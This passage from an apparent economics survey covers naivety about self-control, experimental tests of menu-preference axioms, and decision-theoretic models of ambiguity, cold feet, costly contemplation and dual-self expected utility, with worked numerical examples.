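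If committing to the salad is worth 10 and committing to the burger is worth 4, five people could value the menu {salad, burger} and choose from it as follows.

| Person | Value she puts on the menu | What she eats | Value of committing to that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated Strotz agent | 4 | Burger | 4 |
| Partly naive, expects to eat the burger half of the time | 7 | Burger | 4 |
| Fully naive | 10 | Burger | 4 |
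| Resists at a cost of 5, as she expects | 5 | Salad | 10 |
| Expects to resist at a cost of 5, but often fails | 5 | Each half of the time | 7 |

For the first three, the gap between the two values measures how naive they are. This gap also explains why naive people do not ask for the commitment they need. The fully naive woman would gain 6 from having only the salad available, but she would pay nothing for this because she expects to eat the salad anyway.

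The last two rows show why the definition suits people who have no self-control costs. Both women would rather commit to what they actually choose than face the menu, so neither counts as naive, although the last one overestimates her self-control. Comparing the menu with {burger} is a better test. If she prefers {salad, burger} to {burger}, she must expect to eat the salad at least some of the time. Lipman and Pesendorfer call it self-deception if someone has this preference and then always eats the burger, which violates their Sophistication axiom.

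In Toussaert's experiment, almost all the subjects who ranked the menus as if they would resist the story did resist it, but sophistication was less common in the sample as a whole. Nearly half of the people who read the story had expected not to. Yet subjects on average overestimated how often they would read it, so pessimism was at least as common as naivety.

Gym members were more optimistic. Carrera and colleagues model them as quasi-hyperbolic discounters and estimate that members applied an extra factor of 0.55 to future rewards on average, but expected to apply one of 0.84. The members were therefore aware of only about a third of their bias towards the present.

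Being partly aware of a self-control problem can be worse than not noticing it, because it may lead a person to accept a commitment that is too weak. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* describes another savings experiment in the Philippines, in which 27 per cent of people accepted an account with regular instalments and 42 per cent accepted one that restricted withdrawals. Clients with the instalment account chose their own penalty for missing a payment. More than half defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalty too low. The clients who seemed most aware of their bias towards the present were less likely to sign up and less likely to default.

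In five experiments, *Choosing more aggressive commitment contracts for others than for the self* found that people were more willing to choose a severe contract for someone else than for themselves. A severe contract might, for example, send forfeited money to a cause the person opposes. Participants thought such contracts would work better on other people.

Naivety also complicates the finding that people who take up commitment tend to be those who would have resisted temptation anyway. Danzer and Zeidler found this in the canteen, and Toussaert cites two field experiments with a similar pattern. In one, shoppers who committed to a basket of groceries were less likely to have switched to unhealthy food before. In the other, employees who committed to going to the gym often went already. Self-control costs would explain this pattern, but it would also appear if the people with the worst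 self-control were the least aware of it. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to measure expectations as well as choices, as Toussaert did, and few field studies have done so.

### Which axioms the experiments test

Toussaert's experiment tests Set Betweenness on one pair of options. The axiom requires the menu containing both options to rank between the two single-option menus, or level with one of them. At least 49 of the 120 subjects (41 per cent) violated it in their first ranking. Most of them ranked the two-option menu above both of the others, and the rest ranked it below both. Random answers would violate the axiom about 46 per cent of the time, because 6 of the 13 possible rankings do. Taking willingness to pay into account reduces the share of subjects who violate it to between 25 and 31 per cent. The self-control formula therefore describes a substantial minority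 of subjects well, but it cannot describe everyone.

Subjects who ranked having the choice first also violate desire for commitment, one of the two axioms with which Dekel and colleagues replaced Set Betweenness. The other axiom, that approximate improvements are chosen, places no restriction on preferences when there are only two options, so testing it requires menus like the seven in the food experiments. Kreps's first axiom fits the data no better than Set Betweenness, since 54 subjects violated it by ranking having no story strictly above having the choice.

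Toussaert asked subjects for a complete ranking of the menus, so their rankings could not violate completeness or transitivity. Their answers about payment provide a partial check, and half of the subjects gave at least one that did not match their ranking. Some of these mismatches may reflect indifference, but 16 subjects ranked two menus as equal and then paid to get one of them. No finite set of choices can test continuity.

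None of these experiments tests Independence for menus, although most of the formulas depend on it. Toussaert assumes a version of it when she pays subjects by drawing menus at random, but the draw comes before they choose from the menu, so her design needs only the ordinary axiom for lotteries over prizes. The disputed part concerns a draw that comes after the choice. An experimenter could test it by asking what people would pay to remove a temptation when their choice will count only half the time and they will otherwise get the safe option. Under Independence, they should pay half as much as when the choice always counts. If resistance gets disproportionately harder as temptation grows, people who resist should pay less than half.

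## Ambiguity in preferences over menus

A tempted person worries about what she will want later, and she may also worry about probabilities she does not know. She might receive an option from a set without knowing the odds of each, lose confidence in her estimate of the odds before she has to choose, or not know how likely each of her possible future tastes is. Economists have modelled each of these situations with a ranking of menus, and some of the resulting formulas have the same form as those for temptation.

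### When nature chooses from the set

A bet on red from Ellsberg's unknown urn pays $100 with a chance that could be anything from 0 to 1. We can write the bet as a set of lotteries, one for each possible chance. Mathematically, this set is a menu, but the person who holds the bet does not choose from it. Olszewski (2007), in *Preferences Over Sets of Lotteries*, studies a decision maker who picks a set of lotteries in period 1. In period 2, "Nature", meaning whatever determines the outcome when no person does, picks the lottery she consumes from that set. The larger the set, the vaguer her information about what she will get.

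A decision maker who satisfies Olszewski's axioms values a set by

U(A) = (1 − c) × (the maximum of u(x) over all x in A) + c × (the minimum of u(x) over all x in A),

where c is the weight she puts on the worst case. With c = 1 she considers only the worst lottery in the set, as someone who follows the maxmin rule would. If $100 is worth 100, she values a bet on either colour from the unknown urn at 100(1 − c), and a bet on the known urn at 50. A value of c above one half therefore produces the majority's answers to Ellsberg's questions. A value below one half produces the minority's, which the maxmin rule cannot explain.

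The self-control formula gives exactly the same function if the temptation utility is v = −cu, with c between 0 and 1, so that the worst options are the most tempting:

max (u + v) − max v = max (1 − c)u − max (−cu) = (1 − c) max u + c min u.

The last step holds because 1 − c is not negative and −cu is highest where u is lowest.

For example, let the salad and the burger have commitment utilities of 10 and 4, and let c be 5/6. For a tempted woman, the burger is then more tempting than the salad by 5/6 × 6 = 5. She orders the salad, but resisting the burger lowers her utility by 5, so the pair is worth 5 to her. Another woman feels no temptation, but the kitchen will choose which of the two dishes she gets, and she does not know the odds. She puts weight 5/6 on the worse dish, so she values the pair at 1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × 4 = 5. The two women rank all sets in the same way, so to tell them apart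 an observer has to know whether the woman or the kitchen chooses the dish at noon.

We can tell from the ranking whether v can have this special form, because under that form only the best and worst options in a menu matter. For both women, adding the sandwich, which has a commitment utility of 8, to {salad, burger} leaves the menu's value at 5. In the original example of self-control, the sandwich was a useful compromise and raised the value to 6. Olszewski's formula does not allow this increase.

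A more general theory of ambiguity does allow it. Dumav and Stinchcombe (2013), in *The von Neumann/Morgenstern Approach to Ambiguity*, derive Olszewski's formula from a rule for acts, by replacing each act with the set of lotteries it produces under the various priors. They then characterise all continuous linear rankings of such sets. The value of a set is a weighted sum of best cases and worst cases, and each may be judged by a different utility function. Since the minimum of a function is minus the maximum of its negative, every self-control formula fits this description:

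max (u + v) − max v = max (u + v) + min (−v).

With the sandwich on the menu, the best case under u + v is 11 and the worst case under −v is −5, for a total of 6. So a person facing nature could also rank menus the way the woman who welcomes the sandwich does. But that person would have to judge good outcomes by one utility function and bad outcomes by another, which is harder to interpret as an attitude to unknown odds. Dumav and Stinchcombe use this extra freedom to model people whose relative aversion to ambiguity is not constant.

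### Looking at the whole set

In Ahn (2008), in *Ambiguity Without a State Space*, every lottery in the set counts. The decision maker has a measure μ that says how likely she thinks each lottery is. When she learns that the true lottery lies in the set A, she restricts μ to that set and takes an average:

U(A) = the average of φ(u(x)) over all x in A, weighted by μ.

The decision maker applies the function φ to the expected utility of each lottery before averaging. Ahn attributes ambiguity aversion to the concavity of φ and to how μ weights the lotteries.

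Suppose $100 is worth 1, φ is the square root, and μ treats all chances of winning as equally likely. If the chance may be anything from 0 to 1, the average of its square root is 2/3, so she values the bet the same as a known chance of 4/9, or about 44 per cent. If she learns that the chance lies between 0.25 and 0.75, the equivalent known chance rises to about 49 per cent. The midpoint is one half in both cases, but the chance varies less in the narrower range.

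Averaging can also violate Set Betweenness, which would rule out the self-control formula. Suppose φ is linear, so that she takes the average chance. If the chance is below 0.2 or above 0.8, the average is 0.5. If it is between 0.2 and 0.4 or above 0.8, the average is 0.6. The union of these sets is all chances below 0.4 or above 0.8, and its average is only 0.43. Both sets include the favourable range, but their union counts it only once while including both unfavourable ranges.

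*Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) finds both approaches too narrow. Ahn's theory covers only sets with the same dimension as the space of all lotteries, which excludes a set as simple as {salad, burger}. Olszewski's formula gives the same value to any two bets that correspond to the same set of lotteries, even when they seem to differ in their chances of winning. Suppose one bet is on black from an urn of black and white balls, and another is on red from an urn of red, yellow, green and blue balls, with unknown proportions in both urns. The chance of winning either bet may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so both correspond to the same set of lotteries. Someone who is neutral towards ambiguity would presumably treat the first as a chance of one half and the second as a chance of one quarter, but the formula would then need c = 1/2 for the first urn and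 c = 3/4 for the second.

Gajdos and colleagues therefore keep the information separate from the bet. Their decision maker ranks pairs (P, f), where P is the set of probabilities that her information allows and f is an act. She values a pair by

V(P, f) = the minimum, over all p in C(P), of the expected utility of f under p.

C(P) is the set of probabilities she takes seriously, and under their axioms it always lies inside P. With further axioms, she shrinks P towards its centre by a fixed proportion, and the formula becomes

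V(P, f) = (1 − ε) × (expected utility of f at the centre of P) + ε × (lowest expected utility of f over P).

The centre is the Steiner point of the set. To find it, we take the farthest point of the set in each direction and average these points, giving every direction equal weight. For a line segment, this is the midpoint.

| Bet | Possible chance of winning | Olszewski, c = 0.7 | Gajdos and colleagues, ε = 0.4 |
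|---|---|---|---|
| Red, known urn | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| One of two colours, unknown proportions | 0 to 1 | 30 | 30 |
| One of four colours, unknown proportions | 0 to 1 | 30 | 15 |

This explains how a woman who knows that Ellsberg's urn may hold any number of red balls can act as if the chance of red were between 0.3 and 0.7, which is the range from 0 to 1 shrunk towards its midpoint by 60 per cent. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, we can infer her range from her bets but cannot say how much of it comes from her information and how much from her caution. Here her information is given, so we can attribute the rest to her attitude.

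An observer can measure ε by asking what known chance she would accept in place of an unknown one. With two colours, she accepts a known chance of 30 per cent, which is 20 points below the centre. The worst case is 50 points below, so she gives up 40 per cent of the distance to it. With four colours, she gives up 10 points out of 25, again 40 per cent. Gajdos and colleagues prove that, given their other axioms, this proportion is constant exactly when the shrinking formula holds. Their comparison of two people's attitudes to imprecision works even if the two have different attitudes to risk.

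A smaller set of probabilities can be worse news than a larger one. Someone who has bet on red, for example, would rather know nothing about the urn than learn that it contains no red balls, even though that information is perfectly precise. Gajdos and colleagues therefore do not assume that people always prefer a smaller set, and they compare the precision of two sets only under restrictive conditions.

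### Cold feet

The person in these models never chooses from the set, but in *Cold feet* (Epstein and Kopylov, 2007) she does, and ambiguity creates the temptation. Epstein and Kopylov start from psychological studies which found that people, such as students about to take a test, lose confidence in their prospects as the decisive moment approaches. They consider someone who picks a menu of acts in advance, picks an act from it later, and only then learns the state. In advance she is calm and has a single prior p, but she knows that when she picks an act she will be anxious and tempted to assume the worst.

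Let u(h) be the expected utility of act h under p. Let V(h) be its lowest expected utility over a closed and convex set of beliefs Q that contains p. The value of a menu is

U(A) = (the maximum of u(h) + κV(h) over all h in A) − κ × (the maximum of V(h) over all h in A).

This is the self-control formula with v = κV. The number κ, which is at least zero, measures how strongly her anxiety affects her.

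A bet pays $100 if an event E occurs. Winning $100 has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0. The prior probability of E is 0.6, but the lowest probability of E in Q is 0.3. The alternative is a lottery that pays $100 with probability 0.5 in every state. It is worth 0.5 both before and after she becomes anxious, because her pessimism concerns only unknown probabilities.

| κ | Bet on E: u + κV | Safe alternative: u + κV | κ × highest V | Value of the pair | What she does |
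|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.55 | Keeps the bet |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Abandons the bet |

Committing to the bet is worth 0.6, so in both cases she would like to remove the safe alternative. With κ = 0.25, she keeps the bet, but overcoming her anxiety reduces its value by 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.05. With κ = 1, keeping the bet would reduce its value by 0.2, while abandoning it loses her only 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so she abandons it. She does so whenever κ exceeds one half.

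When she picks an act, her choices follow the ordinary maxmin rule for a set of beliefs between p and Q. Each belief is a weighted average of p, with weight 1/(1 + κ), and a belief in Q, with weight κ/(1 + κ). The lowest probability of E in the set is 0.54 for κ = 0.25 and 0.45 for κ = 1, and she keeps the bet only if this probability is above 0.5. An observer who saw only this choice would conclude that she was averse to ambiguity. Her earlier wish to remove the safe alternative shows that she did not want to act on that aversion.

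Someone with cold feet thinks worse of every uncertain prospect, and the formula models this by finding the worst belief in Q separately for each act. Replacing p with a single, more pessimistic prior would not have this effect. If she came to believe that E had probability 0.3, a bet *against* E would rise in value from 0.4 to 0.7, and she would be tempted to give up the safe alternative for it.

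### Why cold feet conflict with Independence

Suppose the highest probability of E in Q is 0.8, and consider a bet against E, which is worth 0.4 in advance and 0.2 in the worst case. Mixing the bet on E half and half with this bet gives a hedge worth 0.5 under every belief. Mixing the safe alternative with it in the same way gives 0.45 in advance and 0.35 in the worst case, so this second mixture does not tempt her. She now has no reason to commit, whereas before the mixing she wanted to remove the safe alternative. Independence would require her to want commitment in both cases.

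Epstein and Kopylov keep Independence where hedging cannot interfere. It holds for singleton menus, since these leave the agent nothing to choose when she is anxious. It also holds for menus whose acts all mix one act f with constant acts, because the belief that is worst for f is also worst for every act on the menu.

Epstein and Kopylov strengthen Set Betweenness to make up for some of what they lose. Suppose menu A is strictly better than menu B, and adding B to A changes nothing. Then A presumably already contains both the act she would choose and the act that tempts her most, so adding B should still change nothing if both menus first gain the same options. A similar condition applies when adding A to B changes nothing. This assumes that an act she rejects stays rejected when the menu grows. The diner who switches from salad to sandwich when a burger appears violates that assumption.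 They accept the objection for temptation in general but do not think it matters for pessimism.

Three more axioms describe the temptation. If one act is at least as good as another in every state, the worse act does not tempt her. Nothing tempts her away from a better constant act, because pessimism can only make uncertain acts look worse. If a constant act does not tempt her away from either of two better acts, it does not tempt her away from a mixture of them. This last axiom reflects the value of hedging and gives V its maxmin form. With completeness, transitivity and continuity, the axioms hold exactly when the formula represents her ranking.

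The axiom on constant acts distinguishes cold feet from cravings. A woman who strictly prefers {salad} to {salad, burger} when both meals are certain is tempted away from a better constant act, and changing beliefs cannot explain this temptation.

Unless she is a benchmark agent, her ranking also determines p, Q and κ uniquely. In the ordinary self-control formula, an observer cannot distinguish a strong craving from a weak will. Here V and u agree about constant acts, which fixes the scale of V. To find V for the bet on E, an observer can pair the bet with constant acts of lower and lower value until she no longer minds having the alternative on the menu. She stops minding once the alternative is worth 0.3 or less, so V for the bet is 0.3. Her loss of 0.05 when the alternative is worth 0.5 then gives κ = 0.05/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

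Two people can therefore be equally pessimistic but differ in how often they give in. If they share p and Q, they want to commit at the same menus of two acts, but the one with the higher κ, whom Epstein and Kopylov call more panicky, gives in more often. One person is more pessimistic than another if she prefers committing to one act over keeping a pair whenever the other does. This holds exactly when they share the same u and p and the less pessimistic person's Q is either the same as the other's or the other's shrunk towards p.

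Replacing the minimum in V with a maximum describes a person who becomes *more* optimistic to feel better about her options. Suppose the safe alternative is worth 0.65, κ is 1 and the highest probability of E is again 0.8. She would commit to the safe alternative if she could, because with both available she takes the bet, and the pair is worth only 0.6.

Epstein and Kopylov do not regard any of this as irrational, because E has no objective probability. They assume that she foresees her own loss of confidence, but they know of no definitive evidence that people do. Their examples of commitment are couples who announce their engagement widely, which makes it harder to back out of the wedding, and investors who delegate their decisions. Both have other obvious explanations, so they illustrate the model without testing it. One could test it by offering people the chance to remove a safe alternative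 before an uncertain venture, and checking whether they still want to remove it when the venture is hedged.

### Unknown odds over one's own tastes

Dekel and colleagues wanted to describe people who know that they cannot foresee everything. They invited others to find an equivalent of Ellsberg's urns, that is, a sensible response to unforeseen circumstances that violates their axioms. Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, propose the desire to randomise as an example.

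The agent has a coarse picture of the future. An investor, for example, may have a list of political and economic events that affect returns and even know their probabilities. But if the events leave out other details that affect returns, each event is consistent with more than one return, so she cannot calculate the odds of each return. In the extreme case, she knows only that something will happen, which is consistent with any odds.

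Suppose a student has to commit to a drink for the first of March and is indifferent between cocoa and lemonade. She suspects that something she cannot describe will make one of them the wrong choice. She may then strictly prefer a gamble between them to either drink, although independence requires her to be indifferent among all three.

Epstein and colleagues explain this by imagining that nature fills in the missing details to her disadvantage after she has chosen. Tossing a coin to choose her drink protects her only if the coin lands after nature moves, since no single set of details can spoil both drinks. If it lands before, nature can still spoil whichever drink she got. The usual defence of Independence assumes that she does not care when the coin lands, but here she does. Saito later showed how a person's ranking of sets of acts can reveal whether she believes that randomising protects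 her in this way.

In their first model, the agent expects to know her taste by the time she chooses from the menu, but does not know the odds of each taste:

U(A) = the minimum, over all π in Π, of ∫ max over x in A of w(x) π(dw).

Here w is a possible future taste, and Π is a set of probability distributions over tastes. If Π contains only one distribution, this is the formula for uncertain tastes with no negative weights. Suppose each taste makes one drink worth 1 and the other 0, and the probability that she will want cocoa lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Either drink alone is worth 0.3, a fifty-fifty gamble between them is worth 0.5, and the menu with both is worth 1. If the odds were known to be one half, either drink alone would be worth 0.5, so the unknown odds raise her gain from having both drinks on the menu from 0.5 to 0.7.

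Two axioms replace Independence. The first requires a mixture of two menus to be at least as good as the worse one. The second requires Independence to still hold for mixtures with menus whose value she is certain of. To make sense of the second axiom, Epstein and colleagues assume that one prize is the worst under every taste, and that its utility and that of the favourite prize do not vary with her taste. This fixes the utility scales, which allows them to call Π a set of probabilities. They admit that fixing a worst prize in advance is "excess baggage". Even with this assumption, the ranking identifies only the smallest Π that works, because menus are too limited a collection of objects to determine Π uniquely.

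### When the uncertainty lasts

The student may instead expect still to be unsure when she picks her drink. In the second model of Epstein and colleagues, she receives a vague signal before choosing. It tells her that her taste lies in some set S but nothing about the odds within S, so she considers the worst taste in the set:

U(A) = ∫ max over x in A of [min over w in S of w(x)] μ(dS).

There is no ambiguity about the signals, and μ gives their probabilities.

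Suppose she will learn her taste half of the time and otherwise learn nothing. When she learns nothing, the worst case for either drink is 0, so {cocoa, lemonade} is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If the menu also offers a fifty-fifty gamble between the drinks, she can take it when she is uninformed and get an expected 0.5 whatever her taste, which raises the menu's value to ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. In the first model the gamble adds nothing, because she knows which drink she wants by the time she chooses. An observer can therefore learn whether she expects her uncertainty to last by asking whether she would pay to add the gamble to the menu.

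This model needs a ranking of lotteries over menus, not just of menus. The lotteries resolve before the agent receives a signal or chooses anything, and her ranking of them satisfies ordinary independence. Under the main new axiom, Dominance, she finds one lottery at least as good as another if it is at least as likely to give her a menu with a good enough option, whatever standard she might later use to decide what is good enough. This richer ranking determines μ uniquely once the utilities of the best and worst prizes are fixed.

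A desire to randomise is evidence of ambiguity about tastes, but it cannot show where the ambiguity comes from. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the axioms of their first model also fit an agent who foresees every possible taste in full detail and is unsure only how likely each one is. She would rank menus exactly as someone with a coarse picture of the future does.

### Thinking it over

Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, start from the same kind of coin toss and reach the opposite conclusion. A coin will decide whether someone eats at a seafood restaurant, which serves tuna and salmon, or at a steak restaurant, which serves filet mignon and ribeye. She can order after the toss or choose a dish for each restaurant beforehand. If working out what she wants takes effort, she would rather wait, because planning for both would waste half the effort.

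Their formula is

U(A) = the maximum, over all μ in M, of [∫ max over x in A of w(x) μ(dw) − c(μ)].

Each μ describes what the agent might learn about her tastes by thinking in a certain way, and c(μ) is the cost of thinking that way. The measures in M need not be probabilities, because each weight again combines a taste's likelihood with its strength. Ergin and Sarver's agent takes a maximum because she picks the measure herself, whereas Epstein and colleagues' agent takes a minimum because she fears the worst measure over tastes.

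Suppose a student thinks she is equally likely to want cocoa or lemonade and can find out which through effort that lowers her payoff by 0.2. Tea is worth 0.8 to her in either case. The table compares her with a student who will learn her taste without effort, under known and unknown odds.

| Menu | Free learning, known odds | Free learning, odds of 0.3 to 0.7 | Learning costs 0.2, known odds |
|---|---|---|---|
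| {cocoa} | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| {lemonade} | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| {even chance of cocoa or lemonade} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {cocoa, lemonade} | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| {tea} | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Equal mixture of {cocoa, lemonade} and {tea} | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The student in the last column is indifferent between tea and the choice of cocoa or lemonade, but she likes a mixture of the two menus less than either. In the mixture, her choice between cocoa and lemonade counts only half of the time, but thinking about it takes as much effort as before. Ergin and Sarver's main axiom, aversion to contingent planning, says that a mixture of two menus is never better than the better of them. Mixing two equally good menus can therefore only hurt her, whereas in Epstein and colleagues' first model it can only help the agent.

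The two students differ most clearly on singleton menus. The student who does not know the odds prefers the gamble to either drink alone. The student who finds thinking costly is indifferent, because thinking cannot improve a choice she has already made. Ergin and Sarver build this indifference into the formula by requiring every μ in M to give a single lottery the same average utility, so thinking may inform her but never makes her more optimistic. In an early draft, Ergin and Sarver (2005) pointed out that this condition would not suit a model of ambiguity, where different beliefs have to assign different values to a single lottery.

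The corresponding axiom concerns mixtures with a single lottery. Her ranking of two menus must be the same whether both are mixed with cocoa or both with lemonade, in the same proportion, because her choice is equally likely to count either way. The student who does not know the odds violates this axiom, because lemonade hedges cocoa and more cocoa does not. Ergin and Sarver add Kreps's first axiom, completeness, transitivity and a continuity condition similar to the one in Dekel and colleagues' corrigendum. Their version uses a good and a bad single lottery instead of the good and bad menus, so it also implies that she is not indifferent among all single lotteries. All these axioms hold exactly when the formula represents her ranking and she strictly prefers some single lottery to another.

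Ergin and Sarver also show that the ranking determines M and the costs uniquely, up to the scale of utility and a constant, if M leaves out ways of thinking that she never needs. Each menu gives a lower bound on the cost of learning her taste, and the cost is the highest of these bounds. For example, {cocoa, lemonade} would be worth 1 if learning were free, but she values it at 0.8, so learning must cost at least 0.2. Someone with lower costs would still prefer the pair to a drink slightly better than tea.

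Although thinking is costly, this agent never prefers a smaller menu. She doesn't need to remove an option to avoid agonising over it, because she decides how much to think and can always ignore the option. Epstein and colleagues' agents never want fewer options either. Someone who does want fewer may have cold feet, feel tempted or fear regret. Ergin and Sarver leave open how to combine temptation or regret with the cost of thinking.

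## Optimism and Pessimism as two selves choosing a belief

Dual-self expected utility (DSEU), a rule for ranking acts, combines a maximum like Ergin and Sarver's with a minimum like that of Epstein and colleagues. Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, describe it as a game between two selves. Optimism first picks a set of beliefs from a fixed collection of sets. Pessimism then picks the worst belief in that set, and the agent uses this belief to value the act. In symbols,

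The value W(f) of an act f is the maximum, over all sets P in the collection, of the minimum expected utility of f over all p in P.

If the collection contains only one set, Optimism has no choice to make and the agent follows the maxmin rule. If every set contains only one belief, Pessimism has no choice to make and the agent values each act by its best case.

The table applies the formula to bets of $100 on Ellsberg's unknown urn, where $100 has utility 100.

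| Chances of red that Optimism can pick from | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| One range, 0.3 to 0.7 | 30 | 30 |
| Two ranges, 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 | 40 | 40 |
| Two ranges, 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.7 | 60 | 60 |
| Any single chance from 0.3 to 0.7 | 70 | 70 |

In the second row, when the bet is on red, Optimism chooses the range 0.4 to 0.7 for the chance of red, and Pessimism picks 0.4. When the bet is on black, Optimism chooses the other range, and Pessimism picks a 0.6 chance of red. A bet on the known urn is worth 50, so the first two rows match the majority's answers to Ellsberg's questions. The last two rows match the minority's answers, which maxmin cannot produce. The ranges overlap in the second row but not in the third, and this difference matters in general.

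### Dropping uncertainty aversion

DSEU keeps certainty-independence from Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maxmin but drops uncertainty aversion. Chandrasekher and colleagues prove that a ranking of acts has a DSEU representation exactly when it is complete, transitive, monotonic and continuous, satisfies certainty-independence, and does not rank all acts equally. An agent with such a ranking may like some hedges and dislike others, but mixing two acts with the same constant act never changes how she ranks them.

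The difficult part of the proof is building the collection from the ranking. Let W(f) be the utility of the known lottery that she finds exactly as good as act f. For each act f, Chandrasekher and colleagues give Optimism the set P_f of all beliefs under which f's expected utility is at least W(f). If Optimism picks P_f, Pessimism cannot lower the value of f below W(f).

Optimism must also be unable to raise the value of f above W(f) by picking a set P_g built for another act g, so P_g must contain a belief under which the expected utility of f is at most W(f). Suppose it contained none. Certainty-independence lets us shift utilities by constants, so we can take both acts to be worth 0. Then f would have a positive expected utility under every belief that gives g a non-negative one. By a standard separation argument, f would give a strictly higher utility in every state than some non-negative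 multiple of g. That multiple is also worth 0 by certainty-independence, so monotonicity would make f worth more than 0, contradicting W(f) = 0.

In the second row of the table, this construction gives Optimism a set of beliefs for each bet. The first set contains every chance of red of at least 0.4, and the second contains every chance of at most 0.6. These sets include beliefs that Pessimism would never pick, such as certainty of red in the first. The full proof therefore keeps only the beliefs in each set that are among the *relevant priors*, the smallest closed and convex set of beliefs that every representation of the ranking needs. In this example, the relevant priors are the chances of red from 0.4 to 0.6.

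With only two states, DSEU adds little. The agent in the second row ranks acts exactly as a maxmin agent with the range 0.4 to 0.6 does, and the agent in the third row always uses the best case in that range. The richer attitudes arise only with at least three states.

### A ranking of acts, not of menus

DSEU shares some ideas with theories of menus, but it is not one of them, because it ranks acts and the sets in its formula contain beliefs rather than options the agent later chooses from.

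Chandrasekher and colleagues cite the two-self models of Bénabou and Pycia and of Fudenberg and Levine as precedents. The selves in those models disagree about tastes, whereas Optimism and Pessimism share a utility function and disagree only about which belief to use. The agent also has no earlier period in which she could restrict either self. Her ranking of acts therefore cannot show a desire for commitment, and all her choices can be explained without two selves.

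The formula equally well describes a single self who has a feasible set of ambiguity attitudes, each a maxmin rule with its own set of beliefs, and adopts whichever makes the act look best. She resembles Ergin and Sarver's agent, who decides how to think about her menu. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) strengthens the resemblance by making smaller sets of beliefs more costly, as if ruling out a belief took thought. DSEU is the case without these costs. But the agent never gets to choose between feasible sets, as she can between restaurants, so an observer never sees how she would rank them.

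The formula also resembles Gul and Pesendorfer's lemma for finite menus under Set Betweenness, which takes a maximum of a minimum over pairs of options from the same menu. Reversing the two steps makes no difference in the lemma, but it can change an act's value in DSEU. With the two separate ranges in the third row, a bet on red is worth 60, but it would be worth 40 if Pessimism picked the range and Optimism then picked the belief. With Pessimism still moving first, replacing the two ranges with the single range 0.4 to 0.6 restores the value to 60. Chandrasekher and colleagues prove that some replacement of this kind always exists, so we cannot tell from choices among acts which self moves first.

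### How overlap measures Pessimism's power

If some belief p belongs to every set in the collection, Pessimism can always choose it, so no act is worth more than its expected utility under p. A complete hedge, as Chandrasekher and colleagues call it, is a constant act formed by mixing several equally good acts. Because the hedge is constant, its value equals the weighted average of those acts' expected utilities under p, each of which is at least the acts' common value. The decision maker therefore likes the hedge at least as much as each act.

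Chandrasekher and colleagues prove the converse too, and extend the result to stronger and weaker kinds of overlap.

| What the sets share | Name of the attitude | Mixtures of equally good acts that are never worse than the acts |
|---|---|---|
| Every set contains all the relevant priors | Uncertainty aversion | All mixtures |
| All the sets have at least one belief in common | Absolute ambiguity aversion | Complete hedges |
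| Any k of the sets have at least one belief in common | k-ambiguity aversion | Complete hedges of k acts |

The first row is maxmin. An agent is absolutely ambiguity averse if some expected-utility maximiser would choose an uncertain act over a known lottery whenever the agent would.

An example by the economist Mark Machina shows why someone might satisfy the second condition but not the first. A box holds 100 balls. Fifty are red or blue and fifty are green or purple, but the proportions within each group are unknown. Akita and Nakamura describe four bets on the colour of a ball, with prizes in dollars.

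| Bet | Red | Blue | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| f₂ | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| f₃ | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| f₄ | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The value of f₂ depends on the split between green and purple, and the value of f₃ depends on the split between red and blue. The values of f₁ and f₄ depend on both splits. Someone who dislikes ambiguity may therefore prefer f₂ to f₁ and f₃ to f₄. Olivier L'Haridon and Laetitia Placido found this pattern in an experiment, although maxmin rules it out.

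DSEU allows it. Let utility equal dollars, and suppose Optimism can fix either split at 25 balls of each colour, but not both, and Pessimism controls the other. For f₂, Optimism fixes the split between green and purple, which makes the bet worth 100. By the same reasoning, f₃ is worth 100. For f₁ and f₄, Pessimism can lower the bet's value whichever split Optimism fixes, so each is worth 75. The two sets of beliefs Optimism chooses between share one belief, that all four colours are equally likely, so the agent is absolutely ambiguity-averse. But she is not uncertainty-averse, because an equal mixture of f₂ and f₃ depends on both splits and is worth only 75.

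DSEU cannot account for a second example of Machina's, with 50 balls in one group and 51 in the other. Akita and Nakamura trace this failure to certainty-independence, and their model with costs can accommodate both examples.

### An urn with ten colours

Some evidence contradicts even absolute ambiguity aversion. An urn contains balls of up to ten colours in unknown proportions, and subjects can win $10. Most prefer a known 50 per cent chance of winning to a bet on five of the colours, but many prefer a bet on a single colour to a known 10 per cent chance. Ellsberg conjectured this reversal, and Chandrasekher and colleagues cite laboratory studies by Dimmock and coauthors (2015) and by Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018) that confirmed it.

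Someone who is indifferent between the colours can mix the ten single-colour bets equally and get a known 10 per cent chance. If she prefers a single-colour bet to that known chance, she dislikes a complete hedge of ten acts. But her answer about five colours shows that she likes a complete hedge of two.

The most widely used model of such mixed attitudes is α-maxmin, which applies Olszewski's formula to acts:

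V(f) = α × (its lowest expected utility over P) + (1 − α) × (its highest expected utility over P).

α-maxmin is a special case of DSEU in which Optimism picks one belief from P, Pessimism picks another, and the agent averages them with weights 1 − α and α.

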